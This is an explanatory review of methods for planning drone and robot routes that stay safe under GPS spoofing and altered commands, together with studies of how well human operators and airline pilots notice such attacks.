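The drone's moves change only the believed position, and the attacker's moves change only the true one, so sorting the moves into two groups doesn't change where either position ends up. The check therefore uses the same pair of positions in both games and has the same chance of success in each.

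The theorem does not cover the moments between checks, when the two games are in different states. How to verify a safety requirement in the delayed game therefore depends on what the requirement refers to:

- If it concerns only the believed position, such as never planning a route across a forbidden zone, the solver can examine the drone's own states.
- If it concerns only the true position, such as never entering a forbidden zone, the solver examines every position the drone passes through while the attacker answers the list.
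- If it concerns both, such as never letting the two positions drift more than two cells apart, the solver has to simulate the attacker's answers after each of the drone's moves and look only at where they end.

The extra work in the last case avoids a false comparison between the believed and true positions. Suppose the drone flies four cells north and nobody attacks it. By the time the attacker answers the first move, the believed position is in row 4, while the true position has only reached row 1. The model therefore contains a gap of three cells that never existed in flight. The same difficulty affects costs and rewards. Elfar and colleagues advise counting rewards based on the true position only when that position is known, and they leave a fuller treatment to later work.

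### The corridor with checks

Suppose a check in the corridor succeeds with probability 0.8 wherever the drone is. If the drone flies north twice and then requests a check, the attacker's nine possible pairs of answers all leave it in columns −2 to 2, which are safe, so its guaranteed chance of confirming its position safely is 0.8. If it flies north three times first, one of the attacker's 27 possible sets of answers puts it in the eastern forbidden zone and another puts it in the western one. The guarantee then drops to 0, so the drone needs a check by step two.

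Adding a check at step one raises the chance of confirmation. This check succeeds with probability 0.8, and if it fails, the check at step two still has a 0.8 chance, for a total of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. This assumes that the checks are independent, which may not be true when the same person looks at similar ground twice. If a failure at step one lowered the second check's chance to 0.5, the total would be 0.90. In the companion study, Elfar and colleagues assume that repeating a check does not change its chance of success. Their model also lets the drone repeat a check without moving, so enough repetitions would bring the chance of confirmation as close to 1 as desired. The number of checks the operator has to perform therefore matters as much as their timing.

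A uniform success probability of 0.8 also leaves out the attacker's option of pushing the drone toward places where the operator is likely to fail. Suppose checks succeed with probability 0.9 in every column except column −2, where unbroken forest lowers it to 0.5. With a single check at step two, the attacker can push the drone west twice, into the forest, and the guarantee falls to 0.5. With a single check at step one, the drone cannot yet have reached the forest, so the guarantee is 0.9. Elfar and colleagues point out that the model becomes trivial if the chance of success is the same everywhere. Planning is more interesting when the chance varies, because the drone's route determines where the attacker can push it, and its location determines how likely a check is to succeed.

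### From one confirmed position to the target

On a real map the solver has to make these trade-offs for many routes and starting points. Elfar and colleagues divide the flight into *subgames*. Each one begins at a confirmed position and ends with the next successful check or at a maximum horizon. The final target may be too far away to reach in one subgame, so the designer also marks acceptable checkpoints along the way. For each subgame the solver answers this query:

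⟨⟨drone⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ ¬*hazard* U≤*k* (*locate* ∧ *reach*) ]

The double brackets list the players whose joint strategy the solver searches for, here the drone and the system that schedules the operator's checks. Khakpour and Parker explain that this strategy has to work whatever the other players do. Pmax=? denotes the highest probability the drone can guarantee. The part in square brackets requires the drone to stay out of every forbidden zone (¬*hazard*) until (U) a check succeeds (*locate*) at an acceptable checkpoint (*reach*), which must happen within *k* steps. A drone does not satisfy the query if it arrives safely without knowing where it is, or if it crosses a forbidden zone before confirming its position.

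The algorithm first looks for a strategy with the check at step one, then at step two, and so on. It stops at the maximum horizon, or earlier if it finds no acceptable strategy, because none will work for a longer horizon either. It then drops strategies that fail any additional standard the designer has set. For those that remain, it lists every position where the drone might be when a check succeeds, including positions the attacker has pushed it to. Each new position becomes the start of another subgame, and the process repeats until no new positions appear. The subgames are independent, so several computers can work on different ones at once.

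The last stage joins the subgames into a larger model, which Elfar and colleagues call the *supergame*. Each of its states is a confirmed position together with the strategy the drone will follow from there. The drone has no decisions left to make, so only the attacker and chance affect what happens next. That makes the supergame a Markov decision process with the attacker as the decision-maker. The second query asks for the lowest probability of reaching the target within *n* checks that the attacker can force:

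⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩ Pmin=? [ F≤*n* *target* ]

F means "eventually", and the bound *n* now counts checks rather than steps. Suppose the target is three legs away, every leg has to end with a successful check, each check succeeds with probability 0.8, and the operator can repeat a failed check without added danger. The probability of arriving then depends on the number of checks as follows:

| Checks allowed | Probability of reaching the target |
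|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.512 |
| 4 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.942 |

The value for two checks is zero because the drone cannot finish three legs with only two confirmations, not because it crashes. Each check beyond the third allows for one more failure, and the benefit of adding another gradually shrinks.

### Results on two maps

Elfar and colleagues first tried the method on an eight-by-eight grid, where the forbidden zones included the edge of the map. The probability that a check would succeed depended on how different the believed and true positions looked. The team assigned these probabilities from features such as landmarks and then smoothed them across the map.

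In the one subgame reported in detail, if the attacker could not act during the first two steps, the best time for a check was step four, and the drone could stay clear of the forbidden zones until step six. If the attacker was held back for only the first step, the best time was step three, and by step six no safe route existed.

Across the whole map, the drone needed at least three checks to guarantee any chance of reaching the target. With three, the probability of reaching it was 33.7% if the attacker made the worst possible choices for the drone and 94.4% if the attacker's choices happened to suit it best. Both bounds are calculated from assigned probabilities, so they are weak evidence of how often a real drone would arrive. The gap between them shows how much the attacker's choices matter even when the drone follows the best plan the solver can find.

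The companion study used a ten-by-ten grid and predicted operators' success from experiments with people. The guaranteed chance of a correct check fell as the drone flew longer without one. A check at step six stood out because it required less of a detour than a check just before or after it, and its chance of a correct answer was close to that at steps seven and eight. If the check came after step nine, the solver could not guarantee that the drone would stay out of the forbidden zones until then. Over the whole mission, the drone needed more than four checks for any guarantee of reaching the target, compared with three on the smaller map. The studies used different maps and estimates of success, so the increase cannot be attributed to grid size alone.

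Elfar and colleagues also tested whether a safer route makes the operator's job easier. They computed the shortest route to a target and the safest one. Participants saw a picture of the target and, for each route, a picture of a place where an attacker could divert the drone on that route but not on the other. They then chose which of these two places they were less likely to confuse with the target. One group had no clear preference and said afterwards that they had not had time to examine both pictures. The other group had enough time and more often chose the picture for the safest route. This is weak evidence that the planner's routes help people notice a diversion, since only one of the two groups showed the effect.

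### How fast the model grows

The main practical limit is the number of steps between checks. With eight possible drone moves and three distortions of each, the number of cases can grow by a factor of up to 24 per step. The measured growth was slower, partly because a branch of the game ends when the drone enters a forbidden zone. The companion study reports these figures for its first subgame, from a desktop-class processor with 16 gigabytes of memory:

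| Steps before the check | States | Time to build the model | Time to answer the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 948 | 2.7 s | 0.01 s |
| 4 | 5,976 | 13 s | 0.08 s |
| 5 | 28,345 | 67 s | 0.4 s |
| 6 | 119,078 | 379 s | 3.1 s |
| 7 | 490,021 | 1,549 s | 10.7 s |
| 8 | 2,165,888 | 5,497 s | 44.5 s |

Each extra step multiplied the number of states by four to six. At eight steps, building the model took about an hour and a half, and answering the query took less than a minute. If building time kept growing at the rate of the last row, ten steps would take about 19 hours. The number of states only partly explains the building time, because Elfar and colleagues built a larger seven-step model for the smaller map, with 876,550 states, in 232 seconds. The supergames were small by comparison, and the one for the ten-by-ten map had 12,704 states and took about half a minute to build.

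Parallel computing helps when there are many subgames, but it does not shorten the longest one. A planner that takes an hour and a half for a single starting position has to run before take-off, and a new forbidden zone that appears during the flight could make the result obsolete. Larger cells would reduce the number of steps, but they would also make the plan cruder and, as with the 50-metre cells discussed earlier, could greatly exaggerate how far the attacker can push the drone.

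Much of the growth comes from the list of past moves, which the delayed game has to store. Similar growth occurs in games where a controller always sees events a fixed number of steps late. *Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023) reports that earlier researchers solved such games by adding a queue as long as the delay, which causes exponential growth. The same researchers also designed an algorithm that starts with a short delay and gradually increases it, shrinking the game along the way. Even a simple version was faster than the queue method combined with the best available solvers. The drone's delay, however, ends only when a check succeeds, so the same speedup may not be available.

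Hidden moves can make a model smaller. Khakpour and Parker studied a computer network whose defender cannot see everything an attacker does. They merged sequences of hidden attacker steps that triggered no defence into single steps. In one experiment, the model had about 9.7 million states and transitions when the defender saw everything, and 0.6 million when four kinds of attacker action were hidden. Their proof applies only if the defender can see every action meant to trigger a defence, and it excludes requirements that limit the number of steps, like the one in the drone's query. Merging steps would also be risky for the drone, because the skipped positions could lie in a forbidden zone.

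A third possibility is to remember something more compact than a list of moves. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to pass through one of two doors in a wall. The lower door spans heights 0 to 1 and the upper one 2 to 3. The robot gets a single height reading, which is off by exactly one unit in an unknown direction. If the reading is 1.5, the robot's true height is either 0.5 or 2.5. Both heights are inside a door, so the robot can pass safely without knowing which is right. For other readings, it has time to move up or down until the reading, adjusted for its own movements, lies between 1 and 2. It only has to remember the adjusted reading.

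Their program, Verena, automatically determines what a controller needs to remember and then computes the strategy. It solved 29 of 30 test problems, with a median time of 15.6 seconds, and it handles continuous positions and movements without a grid. Pan and colleagues let the environment make any permitted move but do not assign probabilities to outcomes, which is an important limitation for the drone. Their method can establish whether a strategy is always safe, but it cannot represent a check that works 80% of the time.

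The robot example also shows the danger of simplifying what the controller remembers. If the program recorded only that the height was between 0.5 and 2.5, it would have to allow for heights at which the robot hits the wall and could no longer prove the same strategy safe. A planner that replaces a reachable set with a larger, simpler shape can reject a good plan for the same reason.

### Where the model is too cautious, and where it is too generous

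In the delayed game, the attacker answers the drone's first move after seeing the whole list. Elfar and colleagues acknowledge that this means the attacker knows the drone's moves in advance. If the drone follows a fixed plan, the assumption is a reasonable worst case, since an attacker might have obtained the plan. But it rules out any benefit the drone could get from being unpredictable.

If the check at step two of the corridor example fails, the drone could toss a coin to choose between flying north-west and north-east, then request another check. A real attacker has already pushed the drone toward one side, and half the time the coin sends it back toward the other. This raises the drone's chance of confirming its position to at least 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.88. In the delayed game, the attacker sees the result of the toss before making any moves and can always push the drone over the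 nearer edge, so the chance stays at 0.8. Chatterjee and Doyen note that winning with certainty in a partly hidden game generally requires some randomness, but randomness gives the drone no advantage in the delayed game.

Too much caution can also leave the drone without a plan. If the forbidden zones were in the columns next to the drone, its first move north could end in one. The solver would then find no acceptable strategy, even if the actual attacker were clumsy or did not exist. Elfar and colleagues warn that this can easily happen. A designer could respond by measuring hidden drift more carefully or accepting a lower probability of success, but the solver cannot determine which response is justified.

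Other assumptions favour the drone, including the attack-free start. Since all the subgames have the same structure, the attacker has to pause again after every successful check. If the pause lasts two steps and the check comes at step four, half of each leg is free from attack. In the corridor, such a pause would let the drone delay its check from step two to step four. A real attacker has no reason to pause, and the results from the smaller map show that adding or removing one attack-free step can change both the best time for a check and the length of the longest safe route.

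The model also makes the generous assumption that a successful check gives the drone its exact position, which requires the operator to find the drone's true place on the map. In the companion study, Elfar and colleagues address only whether the map and the camera show the same place, not how to find the drone's actual coordinates. If the operator correctly reports a mismatch at step two in the corridor, that report rules out only column 0. The drone could still be in any of the other four columns, and its next move could still end in a forbidden zone.

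Finally, the drone in the model can detect when a check has failed and request another. If an operator looks at the picture from a diverted drone and wrongly confirms its reported position, neither has a reason to check again, so the second check in the corridor, which raised the guarantee from 0.8 to 0.96, would not take place. The drone could request both checks regardless of the first answer, but it would need a rule for handling conflicting answers.

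## Choosing another planning method

The delayed-action game suits a drone whose position is uncertain, provided the designer knows the map and how the drone moves, and an operator can sometimes confirm where it is. A different method is needed if an attacker alters the drone's commands but not its position readings, if the designer doesn't know how the drone moves in wind, or if there is a second position sensor but no operator.

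### Altered commands and a known model

An attacker who gets into the command link can make a drone fly east when its planner commanded it to fly north. If the sensors are still accurate, the planner can use the drone's actual position to correct the next move. No information is hidden in this case, so an ordinary stochastic game is enough to model the problem.

Researchers often write the task for such a planner in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Its operators include F (eventually), which appears in the drone's second query, and G (always). For example, the formula F(*b* ∧ F *c*) ∧ G ¬*a* requires the drone to visit *b*, then *c*, and never to enter *a*. Software converts the formula into an automaton that tracks progress through the task. The automaton for this formula has four stages: waiting for *b*, waiting for *c*, both visited, and failed.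 The planner combines the stage with the drone's position, because the best move from a cell can depend on whether the drone has already visited *b*. On a grid of 63 cells, that makes 252 combinations.

*Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Niu and Clark, 2019) computes the policy with the highest probability of completing such a task against an attacker who has seen the policy. *Secure Control for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Niu, 2022) sets out the calculation, which first finds the combinations of position and stage from which the controller can guarantee success whatever the attacker does. It then maximises the worst-case probability of reaching one of them.

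The attacker can study the policy for as long as it likes, but both sides choose each move at the same time. Randomness is therefore useful here, although it was not in the delayed-action game. Suppose a drone can leave a cell by two exits and the attacker can block one. If the drone always uses the same exit, the attacker can stop it every time, but choosing by coin toss gets it out half the time.

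In the thesis's main example, a delivery drone has to visit three addresses in order, return home and avoid obstacles. Niu compared the attack-aware policy with an ordinary policy, computed as if there were no attacker, and tested both under attack from eight starting points. The probability of completing the task averaged 65% for the attack-aware policy and 37% for the ordinary one. Niu reports an average improvement of 91%, but that is a mean of relative gains. The largest contribution to it comes from a starting point where the ordinary policy succeeded only 17% of the time. The game had 2,000 states, and a laptop took 80 seconds to build it and 45 seconds to solve it.

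Niu and Clark also address cases where no policy can satisfy every requirement, by minimising the expected number of safety violations while maximising the probability of completing the rest of the task. *Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems to Satisfy Metric Interval Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) adds deadlines, so the attacker can also interfere with timing. In one test, a controller had to bring the water in two tanks to nearly equal levels before a deadline. A policy designed without considering the attacker met the deadline in normal operation but missed it under attack.

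All these guarantees depend on the model's transition probabilities, which Niu estimates by dividing the possible states into regions and simulating many moves from each. The number of regions grows very quickly as the system gains variables, which Niu identifies as the method's main limitation.

### Altered commands and an unknown model

*Secure Planning Against Stealthy Attacks via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2020) presents a method that does not need the transition probabilities. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its strategy through repeated trials that earn rewards. The method assumes the attacker knows the robot's strategy and anomaly detector and sees each command before deciding whether to replace it, so choosing commands at random would not help the robot. The attacker cannot falsify sensor readings, and both sides see the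 robot's true position.

The detector looks for anomalies, which are moves that end somewhere the command should not have led. Some anomalies also happen by chance. If a robot goes astray on one move in ten, and the alarm sounds whenever two or more of the last four moves were anomalies, any four consecutive moves have a 5.2% chance of triggering a false alarm. The first false alarm comes after 47 steps on average.

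The robot wins if it completes the task or if the detector catches the attacker. Taken literally, this rule has two faults, which Bozkurt and colleagues correct:

- Any such detector eventually gives a false alarm, so the robot could win by waiting for one. In the corrected game, an alarm only starts a short period of close inspection, and detection counts only if a real attack takes place during it.
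- Catching the attacker does not finish the task. In the corrected game, the first attack caught removes the attacker, but the robot still has to complete the task. The attacker can therefore give up stealth for one last attack that ruins the mission.

A third fault remains because the model does not penalize inspections. The robot can therefore gain by seeking out places where false alarms are likely and then working while the inspection protects it. The model also assumes that an inspection always catches an attack, and it leaves out the person who carries out inspections.

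Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so the formula has to be converted into rewards. The automaton marks some stages as good and others as bad. A successful run keeps returning to good stages and eventually stops visiting bad ones. The robot earns a reward of 1 − γ at each good stage, and every such visit multiplies later rewards by γ. With γ = 0.99, a run that returns to good stages forever earns 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 1, while a run that visits them only ten times earns about 0.10. This calculation leaves out a much milder discount at ordinary stages. Bad stages shrink later rewards far more sharply. As the discount factors approach 1 at suitable rates, the expected total approaches the probability of completing the task.

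If the automaton has a single pair of good and bad sets and the discount factor is close enough to 1, the algorithm converges to the best worst-case strategy. For more complicated formulas, it converges to a strategy with a known lower bound. Discount factors near 1 make learning slower and less stable.

The two case studies use a grid of seven by nine cells, where the robot moves as intended 80% of the time. The alarm sounds after two anomalies in a row. In the first study, the robot has to travel back and forth between two places separated by a single cell, and eventually stay inside a safe region. It learned to take a long way round to avoid the cell in between, where the attacker could push it out of the safe region with two altered commands. The probability that both commands would work is 0.8² = 0.64. The attacker learned to do nothing for most of the early route and to save its anomalies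 for places where they would do damage.

In the second study, at most two cells separate part of the route from a danger zone. Three altered commands in a row take the robot into the zone with probability 0.8³ = 0.51. The alarm sounds after the second, but by then the robot is next to the zone, and the attacker alters the third command despite the alarm. A detector protects the robot only if the route stays farther from the zone than the attacker can move the robot before the alarm sounds.

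Training took 512,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. At one move per second, that would be about 16 years of flying, so in practice "unknown model" means that the designer has a simulator but no table of probabilities. *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, 2024) adds heuristics that speed up learning and a version that ranks safety first, the rest of the task second and smooth control third.

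Learning can also prepare a drone for false positions, although without the same guarantee. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) adapts a drone's policy to artificially disturbed observations, then tests it on satellite spoofing, which it did not encounter during adaptation. This is a fair test of whether the training carries over, but the false position stays a fixed distance from the true one, so the result is only weak evidence of how the policy would handle an error that grows slowly throughout a flight.

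### Routes that make an attack visible

A planner cannot correct for an altered command if the attacker also hides its effect. In *Secure Trajectory Planning Against Undetectable Spoofing Attacks*, Liu, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2019) consider an attacker who controls both the satellite reading and the commands and knows the planned route. If satellite position is the only sensor, no route is secure, because the attacker can always make the reading match the plan. Liu and colleagues therefore add a radio receiver that estimates the robot's distance from a base station from signal strength, and assume the attacker cannot alter this reading.

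Let *p*ₙ be the planned position and *p* the true one, both measured from the station. An attack is undetectable if both sensor readings match the plan's predictions at every moment. For the signal-strength sensor, this means |*p*| = |*p*ₙ|, so an undetected attacker can move the robot only around a circle centred on the station, with the planned distance as its radius. Hovering is therefore a poor defence, since an attacker could move a hovering drone to the far side of the station without changing either reading.

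The planner can remove this freedom by choosing a route that uses all of the drone's thrust. To keep the distance reading correct, the attacker must reproduce the planned acceleration along the line to the station, and can use only the remaining thrust to push the drone sideways. If the drone has so far been on course and the plan uses 60% of its maximum acceleration along that line, up to 80% remains for sideways movement, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If the plan uses 100%, nothing remains. Liu and colleagues proved that a route is secure exactly when the robot always accelerates at its maximum, directly toward or away from the station, and never passes through the station.

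On a secure route, the robot either follows the planned path or the attack becomes detectable. This does not guarantee arrival, since an attacker who accepts detection can still push the robot off course. Requiring a secure route also rules out many destinations. For example, a drone that starts at rest can fly only along the straight line through its starting point and the station.

A secure route can never be faster than the fastest route, but it is unclear how much slower it is. In one example, Liu and colleagues report that the secure route takes 3.84 time units to fly and the fastest route takes 1.5. Neither figure is consistent with the starting velocity and acceleration limit they state, under which even the fastest trip would take 4 units.

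The proof assumes perfect sensors and no wind. With noisy sensors, an attacker could hide small deviations in the noise, and the exact guarantee would fail. A second trusted base station would probably be more practical than constant full thrust, because the distances to two stations leave at most two possible positions on a flat map.

### Planning with a full belief

A partially observable stochastic game suits a planner that has only partial evidence of the drone's position. The planner keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every observation. Suppose the drone has a 25% probability of being one column west of its route, 50% of being on the route and 25% of being one column east. An operator reports a mismatch between map and camera in 90% of cases when the drone is off course and in 10% when it is not. After such a report, the probabilities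 become 45%, 10% and 45%. The delayed-action game cannot use this report because the report does not determine the drone's exact position.

The starting probabilities are hard to set because they depend on what the attacker chooses to do, so the solver has to work out the belief and both sides' strategies together. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) describes the usual one-sided version, in which the attacker knows both the true state and the defender's belief. The belief can replace the full history of the game, as *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) showed for a pursuer who cannot see a fully informed evader. Using the belief avoids the growing list of moves in the delayed-action game, but the solver has to handle a continuous range of probabilities.

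These methods still require a great deal of computation. Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, tested new solvers on standard problems, including pursuit on a three-by-three grid. They measured exploitability, which is how much worse a strategy does than the best possible one against an opponent who knows how to beat it. On that grid, one of the two older solvers exceeded the two-hour limit when planning three steps, and the other ran out of memory at four. The best new solver found strategies with an exploitability of 0 on one version of the four-step problem and 6 on another. It also produced strategies for other problems at ten steps, but the team could not measure their exploitability with the computing resources it had allotted. Both Duke maps were far larger than the three-by-three grid.

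Limiting how much the controller can remember reduces the computation needed. *Secure Control in Partially Observable Environments to Satisfy LTL Specifications* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2020) gives the defender and the attacker a few memory states each. On a grid of 20 cells, a controller designed without an attacker in mind reached its goal with probability 0.75 when no attacker was present and 0.39 when one was. A controller designed to handle the attacker reached its goal with probability 0.57 when the attacker was present. Increasing the controller's memory from one state to four raised that probability only from 0.53 to 0.57, which is within the variation between runs. The guarantee covers only attackers with a fixed amount of memory, and giving the attacker a second memory state cut the defender's probability of success from 0.57 to 0.48. The search can also miss a good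 strategy.

Tracking uncertainty does not protect a planner whose model assumes that no one has tampered with its sensor readings. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025) studies a robot that cannot observe its position directly and relies on seven range sensors. Altering the sensor readings raised the robot's probability of going to a decoy goal from 0.085 to 0.720.

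### Detecting first and planning afterwards

Two papers from 2026 describe methods that estimate which information is false and then plan with the rest. These methods can handle larger problems but don't provide worst-case guarantees.

*Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) describes a system that detects false broadcasts about the positions of other aircraft, estimates where they come from and plans a route that accounts for the remaining risk. It was substantially safer than a planner that treated every broadcast as true. It needed more computation but could still handle many aircraft. Of the methods above, it is closest to secure trajectory design, although the evidence for it is experimental.

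*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) studies a fleet that collects passengers. Compromised vehicles report false positions to attract requests and then do not serve them. A monitor combines the plausibility of a vehicle's reported position with its record of completing pickups. The pickup record matters because a careful attacker keeps its false position close to the true one. Later planning excludes vehicles that fail the test.

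The fleet's planner uses rollout, which simulates what would follow each possible decision and picks the one with the best result. Rollout normally improves on a simpler rule, but it could do worse than that rule when the simulation included vehicles that would never turn up. In simulations with San Francisco taxi demand, removing these vehicles once they were detected restored rollout's advantage. Looking further ahead therefore does not by itself protect against attack. The remedy would not help a lone drone either, because removing it would leave no vehicle to plan for.

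### Which method to use

| Method | Attacker alters | Planner knows | Guarantee | Main cost | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed-action game | Position reading, within a set drift | Movement rules and chance that a check succeeds | Worst-case probability of safe arrival | Rapid growth with steps between checks | Confirms position |
| Temporal-logic control | Commands, sometimes timing | True state and transition probabilities | Worst-case probability of completing the task | Large models for complex systems | None |
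| Reinforcement learning (Bozkurt and colleagues) | Commands | True state only | Best worst-case strategy, after enough training | Hundreds of millions of trial steps | None |
| Secure trajectories | Position reading and commands | Exact dynamics and a trusted distance | On the path, or attack detectable | Few destinations, constant full thrust | None |
| Partially observable game | Whatever the model includes | A belief about the state | Near-best worst-case result on small problems | Very heavy computation | None, but could act as a sensor |
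| Detect, then plan | Reported positions | Estimates of what to trust | None; tested in experiments | Missed attacks corrupt the plan | None |

The choice depends first on whether the drone's position estimate is reliable. If it is, and the danger is altered commands, temporal-logic control is preferable whenever the designer can estimate the transition probabilities, because it gives a definite worst-case figure with modest computation. Learning makes sense when the designer has a realistic simulator but cannot write down or solve the full model.

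If the position may be false, the choice depends on what evidence the attacker cannot alter. If an operator can establish the drone's exact position, the delayed-action game is the natural choice, and the recurring example is such a case. With a trusted radio beacon and no operator, a secure trajectory is preferable, at least for short legs in line with the beacon. When the evidence is only partial, such as a report that map and camera disagree, a partially observable game is a more faithful model, but current solvers can handle only small areas and a few steps. For large fleets, detecting first and planning afterwards is the realistic option, because losing a few vehicles to false alarms harms a fleet less than a false alarm harms a single-drone mission.

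## Measuring what a supervisor can detect

The delayed-action game takes as an input the probability that a location check succeeds, so its guarantees depend on the accuracy of that number. The corridor example used 0.8. Pajic and Cummings's group at Duke published an experiment in 2018 that measured how well people perform the check. Participants were correct about 80% of the time, but the attacks they faced were easier to notice than the ones the planner has to handle.

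### The RESCHU-SA experiment

Thirty-six people aged 19 to 34 supervised simulated drones in RESCHU-SA. After a tutorial and an 18-minute practice session, each completed two 18-minute test sessions, one with three drones and one with six. Some did the three-drone session first, and others did the six-drone session first.

| | Easier session | Harder session |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 3 | 6 |
| Targets | 6 | 9 |
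| Notifications of a possible attack | 6 | 9 |
| False notifications | 3 | 4 |
| Hazard areas at any time | 21 | 21 |

The participants' main job was to count road intersections in the camera image whenever a drone reached a target. They also had to steer the drones around hazard areas that appeared and disappeared at random. The software that assigned drones to targets was deliberately inefficient, which let the researchers see how much attention participants had left for improving the routes.

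In a real attack, the drone suddenly turned 30 to 60 degrees to the left or right. Ten to 20 seconds later, a notification warned the participant that the drone might be under attack. Seven of the 15 notifications each participant received were false. After each notification, the participant checked the drone's location and either overrode the drone and sent it home or let it carry on. Participants had plenty of time to decide, since they had until the attacked drone left the map or the session ended. They could first steer the drone toward a landmark to get a clearer comparison.

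The 36 participants, who each received 15 notifications, recognised 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms. They missed about 63 of 288 attacks and sent home about 40 drones that were in no danger. In the original figures, the researchers reverse the standard error labels, calling a missed attack a type one error, or false positive, and a wrongly accepted alarm a type two error, or false negative. In standard usage, the false-positive rate was 16% and the false-negative rate 22%.

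In 23 of the 72 sessions, the participant judged every notification correctly, and in another 24 the participant judged more than 80% correctly. Each session had six or nine notifications, so a score above 80% but below 100% means exactly one mistake. Participants therefore made at most one mistake in 65% of sessions. Twelve participants lost one or more drones to an attacker. The group gives this as 17% of participants, but 12 is a third of the 36 participants, and 17% would be right for 12 of the 72 sessions.

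Mistakes were also unevenly spread among participants. If everyone had the same 78% and 84% chances of being right, and each decision were independent, about 15 sessions would have been perfect instead of 23. Some people were probably much better at the task than others. Video game experience was one significant predictor of accuracy. Seven of the 12 people who lost drones had no such experience. Only two participants played daily, and neither made a mistake.

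### Speed, workload and landmarks

Participants who took longer to decide were less accurate (the correlation was −0.375). The group suggests that early detection is better. But ambiguous views are at least as likely to have both slowed people down and caused their mistakes, in which case telling operators to hurry would do harm.

Going from three drones to six raised the average damage from hazard areas from 9.6 to 31.4 on the simulator's scale, or from 3.2 to 5.2 per drone. The number of drones had no significant effect on how accurately people judged attacks or counted intersections. However, participants who spent more time counting were somewhat worse at judging attacks (correlation −0.275). Those who did the harder session first counted more accurately, which the researchers took as a possible sign of fatigue after a single 18-minute session. The results are weak evidence about heavier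 workloads, since the harder session only raised the rate of notifications from one every three minutes to one every two.

Elfar and colleagues sorted 641 attempts to locate a drone in this experiment by the features people compared:

| Feature compared | Share of attempts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain, such as a coastline | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks, such as a distinctive building | 17.0% | 19.3% |

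Road patterns look best, but the evidence is weak. With about 380 attempts using road patterns and about 260 using the other two features combined, a gap of five percentage points could easily arise by chance. Participants also chose which feature to look at, so they may have chosen road patterns wherever the roads were distinctive.

Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, used a hidden Markov model to study the order in which participants acted. The model assumes that a person moves between unobservable mental states, such as searching for a landmark or weighing a decision, and that each state makes some visible actions more likely than others. It estimates these states and how people move between them from the recorded actions. Participants mostly used two strategies, which did not differ significantly in how often they led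 to a correct decision. Designers therefore have no reason from this study to train operators in one rather than the other, though a study of 36 people could miss a moderate difference.

### From picture ratings to probabilities

The planner needs a probability for each pair of true and reported positions, so a single average is not enough. The ten-by-ten map has 10,000 such pairs, far more than participants could test, so Elfar and colleagues built a predictor. They showed people pictures of two places and asked them to rate how alike the places were, from 1 (very similar) to 5 (very dissimilar). Each person rated 100 pairs.

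The predictor's inputs describe each pair of places. The team labelled the terrain, road layout and landmarks by hand, for example as rural, urban or water. They also slid one road pattern across the other to find the best fit, and scored that match from 0 to 1. The predictor averages the outputs of a set of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the ratings.

Let *f̂* be the predicted tendency to see two places as similar, from 0 to 1. The chance of a correct check is *f̂* if the camera and the map show the same place, and 1 − *f̂* if they show different places. Suppose people would rate a pair of different places at 4. Converting that rating linearly to the 0-to-1 scale gives *f̂* = 0.25, so the planner sets an operator's chance of noticing the mismatch at 75%.

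The predictor accounted for about 65% of the variation in the ratings. Its typical error was 0.635, presumably in points on the five-point scale, which corresponds to about 0.16 in probability. Errors of this size matter more in a planner than in a survey, because the planner searches for routes on which checks look likely to succeed and so will tend to favour places where the predictor overestimates the chance of success.

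A more basic problem is that rating two pictures is a different task from checking a drone's position. Two suburbs may look very similar, and get a rating of 2, but differ by one roundabout that a careful operator would find within seconds. The predictor would give that operator only a 25% chance of noticing the mismatch. It could also overestimate the chance for an operator who glances at two fairly different views while counting intersections. Elfar and colleagues trained the predictor on ratings rather than on the results of the 641 real attempts, so there is no evidence yet that operators succeed in three out of four checks when it predicts 0.75.

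### Pilots in flight simulators

Two simulator studies tested people with far more relevant training. For *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues recruited 30 pilots qualified to fly the Airbus A320. Each pilot flew one practice flight and then three flights of about half an hour, each with a different attack on the aircraft's electronics.

Two of the attacks set off false alarms. In one, a warning of approaching ground sounded about 500 feet above the surface, just before landing. Twenty pilots abandoned the approach, which is the standard response. The other ten landed, and seven of them had worked out that the alarm was false. In the other attack, the collision-avoidance system repeatedly reported aircraft that did not exist. Pilots obeyed an average of 4.5 of its instructions to climb or descend before turning down its sensitivity.

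The third attack is closer to the drone's situation because it raised no alarm. It falsified the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, so that the beam led to a point about two kilometres too far along. An aircraft following it was about 107 metres too high. All 30 pilots eventually realised something was wrong. Four corrected their path by eye and landed. The other 26 abandoned the approach, at an average height of 930 feet with just over a minute left before touchdown. Many said the problem became obvious only when they could see the lights beside the runway that show whether an aircraft is too high or too low.

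Those lights gave the pilots independent evidence, which the attacker had not altered, just as the camera picture does for a drone operator. They helped only near the end of the approach and in good weather. Several pilots said the same attack would be much harder to recognise in poor visibility.

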